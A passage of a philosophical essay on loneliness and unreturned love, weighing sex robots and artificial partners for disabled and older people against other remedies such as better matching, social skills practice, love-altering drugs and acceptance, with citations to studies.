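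The bioethicist Nancy Jecker bases her argument on dignity. She uses the idea of capabilities, the central things a person is able to do and be. In *Are sex robots enough?*, Boni-Saenz sets out Jecker's reasoning in five steps.

1. Older people often have disabilities that impair their sexual functioning.
2. Sexual functioning is linked to central capabilities, such as being healthy, feeling and expressing emotions, and forming deep ties with others.
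3. Respect for dignity requires society to take reasonable steps to support these capabilities up to a minimum level.
4. Providing access to sex robots is one of these reasonable steps.
5. Society should therefore make reasonable efforts to provide access to sex robots for older people with such disabilities.

Jecker (2021), in *Sociable Robots for Later Life*, gives the example of Mary, an 82-year-old who can no longer speak coherently or use her right side after a stroke. Her husband, who had cared for her and still made her feel desirable, died a month after the stroke. A robot that only washed and fed Mary would keep her safe, but Jecker thinks one that also cuddled and aroused her would come closest to restoring the life she had. Jecker would put people like Mary first in line, ahead of the young, able-bodied men to whom companies now mostly sell sex robots. Jecker (2020), in *Pride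 or shame?*, adds that for some older people the alternative to a robot is celibacy rather than human intimacy.

Sorell (2020), in *Commentary on Jecker*, thinks the argument should extend to adults of any age who want a sex life and never have one, which might include Anna. Di Nucci, in *Sexual Rights, Disability and Sex Robots*, believes that severely disabled people have a right to sexual satisfaction, and that robots could fulfil it without violating anyone else's right to refuse.

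The fourth step is the weakest. In *Sex robot fantasies*, Sparrow (2021) replies that sex robots are toys, not partners, because sexual activity with only one person in the room is masturbation. If so, a robot could give Mary pleasure and some control over her own body, but not a relationship with another person. Jecker answers that relationships can be worth having without being mutual, such as those between a carer and an unconscious patient, people today and future generations, or a person and a robotic pet. But the patient and the future generations can fare well or badly, so caring for them can do them good. Of these examples, only the robotic pet resembles Mary's robot, and Sparrow doubts that anyone can have a caring relationship with such a thing. Jecker's argument therefore supports supplying sexual aids to people who want them, much as a health service supplies hearing aids, but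 it does not show that society can supply a lover.

A substitute may also confirm a person's exclusion. The Conversation's *Sex, technology and disability* (2018) warns that treating sex robots as the answer to disabled people's loneliness could exclude them further. It quotes a man named David, who wants a husband to love him, two children and a restaurant of his own. A robot would give him none of these, but officials who supplied one might think they had dealt with his case. In *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, some older people were ashamed to have a robot at home because it suggested that they needed care, although others thought a robot could become "a member of the family".

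Wheelchairs can carry a stigma too, and nobody would withhold them for that reason. But a wheelchair gets its user out of the house, so other people can see that a building needs a ramp, whereas a robot lover is company for staying at home. So the worry is much stronger if David gets only a robot than if he also gets help to meet people.

### Whether a machine can provide human contact

People may be owed human company even if nobody owes them love. In 2013 the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee argued for a human right against social deprivation, which she defines as a persistent lack of minimally adequate opportunities for decent human contact. Her examples include prisoners in long-term solitary confinement and old or disabled people left isolated. The right is to opportunities for contact, so it gives nobody a claim to a particular person's friendship or love. The housebound widower of 85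 may well be socially deprived, but Anna, who has colleagues and friends, is not, however unhappy she is about Tomas.

Suppose a prison governor gives a man in solitary confinement a tablet with a friendly chatbot on it. The man may suffer less, and it might be cruel to take the tablet away. But if a court had ordered the governor to end the man's isolation, it would hardly accept the tablet as compliance. The man still belongs to no group, and he can do nothing for the chatbot. Brownlee argues in *Being Sure of Each Other* (2020) that people need chances to contribute to other people's lives, as well as to receive care.

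Jecker replies that ageing societies have too few working-age people to look after everyone, and that the migrants who fill the gap often lack legal protection from abusive employers. If no human carer is available, a machine may be the best anyone can do. That justifies robots as a stopgap, but not when people are available and a government buys robots because it will not pay carers properly. Jecker quotes a 2006 warning from Robert and Linda Sparrow, who imagined a care home where robots wash, feed and entertain the residents, and where residents need never speak to any outsider except relatives and community service workers.

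Machines might do more good by taking over tasks that people would rather not have another person do for them. *Does Humanness Matter?* reports that some older men may be less embarrassed by intimate care from a robot than from a woman. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* likewise accepts robots that help people wash and use the toilet, provided that the robots do not isolate them further. If a robot helped the widower wash, his carer could spend the half-hour talking to him, and the robot would indirectly help to meet the duty of human contact.

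### How the other remedies compare

A person can lack a partner without being socially deprived, and there are several ways to help besides supplying a machine.

| Remedy | What changes | Who must agree | Anna's wish for Tomas | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better matching | Whom people meet | Both people introduced | Unmet | Apps introduce many couples, but algorithms predict attraction poorly |
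| Social skills and places to meet | Anna's habits and surroundings | Anna and those she meets | Usually unmet | Mixed |
| A drug to strengthen love | Tomas's feelings | Tomas and Anna | Perhaps fulfilled, if he wants to love her | Very little |
| A drug to weaken love | Anna's feelings | Anna | Extinguished | Very little |
| Small changes to both sexes | Many people's desires | Everyone changed | Usually unmet | None |
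| Reassigning partners | Everyone's partner | Everyone | Unmet, even if she is assigned Tomas | None |
| Living with the loss | Anna's feelings | Anna | Extinguished | Moderate |
| Artificial partner | Anna's company at home | Anna | Replaced at most | Brief relief, little sign of lasting benefit |

Only the drug that strengthens love could give Anna what she wants from Tomas, and only if he wanted to take it. The other remedies help her find someone else or stop wanting him.

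### Better matching

Dating services are good at introducing people. The sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues found that about 39% of heterosexual American couples who met in 2017 had met online. Whether software can predict who will like whom is much less clear. In 2017 Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel collected more than 100 traits and preferences from people about to go speed-dating, and tried to predict the results with machine learning. The program could partly predict who would like others in general and who would be popular, but not one person's unique desire for another, which is what a matchmaker most needs to know.

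A better procedure for pairing people may not change much. In 2010 Günter Hitsch, Ali Hortaçsu and Dan Ariely estimated the preferences of users of a dating site and applied Gale and Shapley's matching method to those preferences. The stable matches it predicted were similar to the ones users had already found on their own.

Some companies hope that AI "clones" of their customers can go on thousands of simulated dates. Liang's mathematical model of such clones gives a reason to doubt that this would work well. It treats each personality as a point in a space with one dimension for every trait, and each clone as the same point with a random error in every dimension. When personality has many dimensions, meeting just two people and choosing the more compatible one gives a better result, on average, than picking the best match from an unlimited supply of clones. The model optimistically assumes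 that people discover how compatible they are when they meet, but the same errors would affect any matchmaker that relied on imperfect profiles.

AI could still help in simpler ways, such as finding a free evening or suggesting a place to meet. A commenter on *Interpersonal Entanglement* argued that anyone capable of building a catgirl could also build an AI that gave dating advice, and another suggested a matchmaking AI. In 2024 Tokyo's city government launched a dating app that uses AI to suggest matches and requires users to prove that they are single. The app's effect would be hard to measure, because people willing to provide that proof are probably keen to marry anyway.

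### Social skills and places to meet

The evidence that giving lonely people more chances to meet others makes them less lonely is weak. In 2011 Christopher Masi and colleagues combined 20 randomised trials of programmes to reduce loneliness. Programmes that offered more opportunities for contact reduced it by only about 0.06 standard deviations, and training in social skills had no measurable effect. Programmes that helped people question their gloomy assumptions about others did best, reducing loneliness by about 0.6 standard deviations, though only four trials tested them.

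These programmes aimed to reduce loneliness, not to find people partners, so a dance class may help someone like Anna more than their results suggest. A 1975 experiment is closer to her problem. Andrew Christensen, Hal Arkowitz and Judith Anderson arranged practice dates between American students who wanted to date more. The students became less anxious and dated more than students still on a waiting list, whether or not their practice partners gave them feedback. The experiment was small, but it suggests that some people mainly need a few low-stakes practice dates.

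### Drugs that strengthen or weaken love

In *Love Drugs* (2020), the philosophers Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu argue that people might use drugs alongside therapy to preserve a relationship worth keeping or to get over one that harms them. A drug that strengthens love would suit Anna and Tomas less well than a couple who both want to stay together, because Tomas has no evident reason to take it.

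Even for couples, the science is at an early stage. In 2009 Beate Ditzen and colleagues gave 47 couples a nasal spray before they discussed a disagreement, and those whose spray contained the hormone oxytocin behaved more positively towards each other. In 2023 researchers reported that prairie voles, small rodents that usually stay with one mate, still formed pair bonds when bred without the oxytocin receptor. Oxytocin had long seemed essential to these bonds, but the result shows that attachment does not depend on a single mechanism.

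A drug that weakened love would need only Anna's consent. In 2013 Earp, Savulescu and colleagues proposed four conditions for using one:

- The love is clearly harmful and needs to end.
- The person wants to use the drug, and nobody is forcing her.
- The drug would help her to follow her considered goals instead of her immediate feelings.
- She may be unable to overcome the feeling without it.

Anna might meet the first three conditions after three years of misery, but she could hardly know that she met the fourth until she had tried other methods. The authors also worry that families or religious groups would pressure gay people to take such drugs, which is a good reason to insist on the second condition.

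No drug reliably ends love. The closest test may be a Canadian trial with 61 people distressed by a romantic betrayal. They took propranolol, a blood-pressure drug that may weaken the emotional force of a memory, and then recalled the betrayal. Their symptoms improved, but the trial had no placebo group, and such distress often fades by itself.

### Small changes to everyone's desires

Yudkowsky objected to catgirls and preferred to alter people slightly. In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, he bets that a few psychological nudges to both sexes would remove 90% of the needless frustration from a great many people's relationships. People would still love partners who were not tailored to them. The 90% figure is a guess, and nobody has tried anything like this.

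One of Yudkowsky's examples is how often men and women want sex. Suppose a typical man would like it four times a week and a typical woman twice. If both moved to three, the gap would disappear. If a woman chose not to change and met a man who had, the gap would still shrink from two to one, so she would benefit from his change without changing herself. But she would also have to compete with women who had changed and now matched him exactly, and she might feel she had to change to keep up. A nudge that is voluntary for each person could therefore become hard to refuse once most people had accepted it. Since Yudkowsky concedes that his wish for the sexes to stay together doesn't oblige anyone else, he has no good answer to someone who wants neither the nudge nor its consequences.

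Nudges of this kind deal with mismatches between groups, so they would not resolve the conflict between Adam and Bilal, who both want Dina. Making attraction mutual would let far more people have their first choice, but it would require changing people's feelings for particular individuals, which is close to giving each of them a love potion.

### Reassigning everyone

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's story about Stephen Grass, a reader proposed a variation in which the AI creates no new people. Instead, it works out that people would be happier with different human partners, breaks up every couple, and puts the new couples on planets too far apart for former partners to reunite. The reader asked whether this would be a utopia.

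In this variation all the partners are ordinary people, yet the scheme still seems terrible. Stephen would lose Helen just as he did in the original, so his complaint cannot be only that his new partner is artificial. If everyone preferred their new partners, the AI would not need separate planets to keep the old couples apart. A planner who only suggested new partners would avoid this objection, but would then be a matchmaker. Anna would gain little even if the AI assigned her to Tomas, since he would not have chosen her.

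### Learning to live with the loss

Most people whose love isn't returned eventually recover without drugs or machines, and usually sooner than they expect. In a 2008 study by Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues, students predicted how upset they would be if their relationship ended. Those who then broke up were less distressed than they had predicted, and those most in love had overestimated their distress the most. The study looked only at breakups, so recovery from love that was never returned may be different.

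Deliberate effort can help people get over someone. In 2018 Sandra Langeslag and Michelle Sanchez asked 24 people who were upset about a breakup to try several ways of thinking about their former partner. Dwelling on the partner's faults reduced their love but made them feel worse. Thinking about something pleasant improved their mood without changing their love. Anna might therefore need to think about Tomas's faults to get over him, and about pleasant things to feel better in the meantime.

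Another reader of Yudkowsky's story observed that people who love someone want that person to be happy, even with somebody else, and can still grieve. Anna could come to be glad that Tomas was happy without her. This would not fulfil her wish to be loved, but she would still care about his happiness, which is part of loving him and which a drug might take away.

Acceptance is easy to recommend to other people. If everyone overlooks David because he is disabled, advising him to want less would excuse them for it. The advice suits Anna's love for Tomas better, because even a fairer society would not have made Tomas love her.

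### Where artificial partners compete and where they could help

Artificial partners compete most directly with places to meet, because both take up Anna's evenings. Suppose a dance class needs 12 people to cover its costs and has 14. If three of them start spending their evenings with artificial partners instead, the class closes and the other 11 lose it too. Dating services have a similar problem in small towns. Artificial partners can also hinder recovery, particularly if Anna's is a replica of Tomas that she talks to every night.

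Artificial partners fit better with remedies that involve practice. In *The Attitudes of Therapists and Physicians on the Use of Sex Robots*, half of 72 sex therapists and physicians could imagine using a sex robot for patients whose social anxiety kept them from having a sex life. Half could also imagine it for patients who had no partner and wanted neither prostitutes nor fleeting acquaintances. A third rejected any use for their patients. These are opinions, not results, but there is some evidence that people can learn from a machine. In a small randomised trial published in 2025, autistic people who practised with a chatbot called Noora learned to reply with more empathy, and the improvement carried over to conversation with a person.

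Unlike most current companions, a practice partner should sometimes be bored or turn Anna down, since people will. It should also end the practice after a while and send her out to meet someone. The students in the 1975 experiment had an advantage because they practiced with other people, so a practice date could turn into a real one.

A company that charges Anna by the month loses her as a customer if the practice works. Dating apps have the same conflict of interest, since they lose two subscribers when a couple is happy together. A clinic or public service with a fixed budget would have less reason to keep her talking to the machine, and could judge the practice by whether she went on more dates.
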